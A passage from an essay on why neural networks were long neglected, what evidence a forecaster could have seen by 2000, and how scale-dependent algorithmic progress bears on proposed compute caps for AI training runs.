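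If ideas were the limit, we should expect surprises. More computing would help only a little until someone found the missing method, and then results would improve suddenly. The 2003 language model fits this pattern because making it seven times larger helped far less than adding modern training methods. A forecaster might be able to tell that something is missing, but not when someone will find it. Even Sutton, who has supported general learning methods for decades, told Patel that the success of neural networks at language surprised him.

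If sociology was what held neural networks back, we should look for other approaches where insiders ignore evidence or nobody has tested the objections. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* lists one such untested objection, that training would get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the error. Hinton told Galanos that people believed this for many years without checking whether networks that stopped improving had reached such a point. They could have checked by measuring how the error changed in every direction. For a neglected approach today, we can ask which experiment would settle the main objection and whether anyone has run it.

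Advocates' confidence is a poor guide to whether a neglected approach will pay off. Hinton's supervisor in the 1970s, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks himself before deciding that they were the wrong approach. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't get his networks to work within six months, but then needed another six months. Lenat kept predicting that Cyc's breakthrough was close. In 1995, both men had been working on their approaches for more than a decade and were sure they were right, but neither had achieved what he had promised.

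### What could people see by 2000?

| Sign | Evidence for neural networks by 2000 |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper trial runs | Clear: hardware for a month-long AlexNet run had fallen from about $181 million to $116,000 |
| Better results with more computing | Good in speech recognition, weak or missing elsewhere |
| Evidence that insiders ignored | Several small experiments in which networks with more weights than examples did well |
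| Success at a hard task | TD-Gammon's backgammon |

The fall in computing prices was the clearest sign but also the least informative. Genetic programming, Cyc and support vector machines could use cheaper computing too, so the fall in prices did little to show which approach would win.

The 1999 speech study was the best evidence of steady improvement, but Bunyip's disappointing run and the success of support vector machines at reading digits were evidence against it.

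TD-Gammon looks more important now than it could have in 2000. It learned backgammon largely by playing against itself. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go in 2016, was in some sense "merely a scaling up of that process". Nobody knew in 2000 that the process would scale so far. Backgammon might have been unusually easy to learn this way, for example because the dice force a program to try many different positions.

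Suppose a fair-minded forecaster in 2000 had judged that evidence this patchy was four times as common among successes as among failures. Starting from the 5 percent average for neglected approaches, she would have given neural networks about a 17 percent chance of success. She would still have expected them to fail, and she might have given genetic programming a similar chance.

### Methods that improve with scale

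All of this assumes that researchers can see how an approach responds to more computing power, which they can't do if every experiment is small. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that compared transformers with LSTMs, attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains in training language models by 2025 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The benefits of both changes grow with scale.

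*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, written in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, considers what follows for the future. If a new method always saved the same share of computing, researchers could discover it as easily in small experiments as in large ones. But if its advantage grows with scale, larger experiments make it easier to notice, even for people who implement it badly. In that case, progress in methods depends partly on growth in computing.

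Methods might therefore improve more slowly if computing stopped growing. The MIT group estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, halving it about every seven months. If every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about twice AlexNet's total, the factor would have been only 155, and the halving time about 13 months. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers, without which progress would have been far slower still.

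These figures are rough extrapolations, and they cover only how well a model predicts text. Forethought thinks that newer ways of improving models after they are trained to predict text, such as rewarding them for correct answers, probably also work better at larger scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

Forethought also gives a reason why progress might not slow. Each level of computing may make a different set of methods worth using, and the number found at one level is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at the next. If computing grew to 10³² FLOP per run and then stopped growing, researchers might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. Progress could then be faster than before, even with constant computing. Sutton is similarly cautious about his bitter lesson. He told Patel that it was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next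 seventy.

The question matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs, such as a 10²⁴ FLOP cap in a proposed treaty that Forethought gives as an example. The treaty's supporters expect the computing needed for a given ability to fall threefold each year, so that after five years a run at the cap would achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, though they call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea. If the computing needed halved every 13 months instead, the factor after five years would be only about 25, so the cap would work better than they expect and there would be less need to restrict research. But the 13-month figure applies to much smaller runs, so the true factor at the cap could be quite different.

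A plan called AI 2040 proposes the opposite policy, which is to slow the search for better methods while letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought sees moderately strong evidence that this wouldn't work, because larger runs would make new methods hard to miss. It argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and somebody would soon notice. But somebody has to try the method first, and residual connections may have gone unused for about five years after they became practical.
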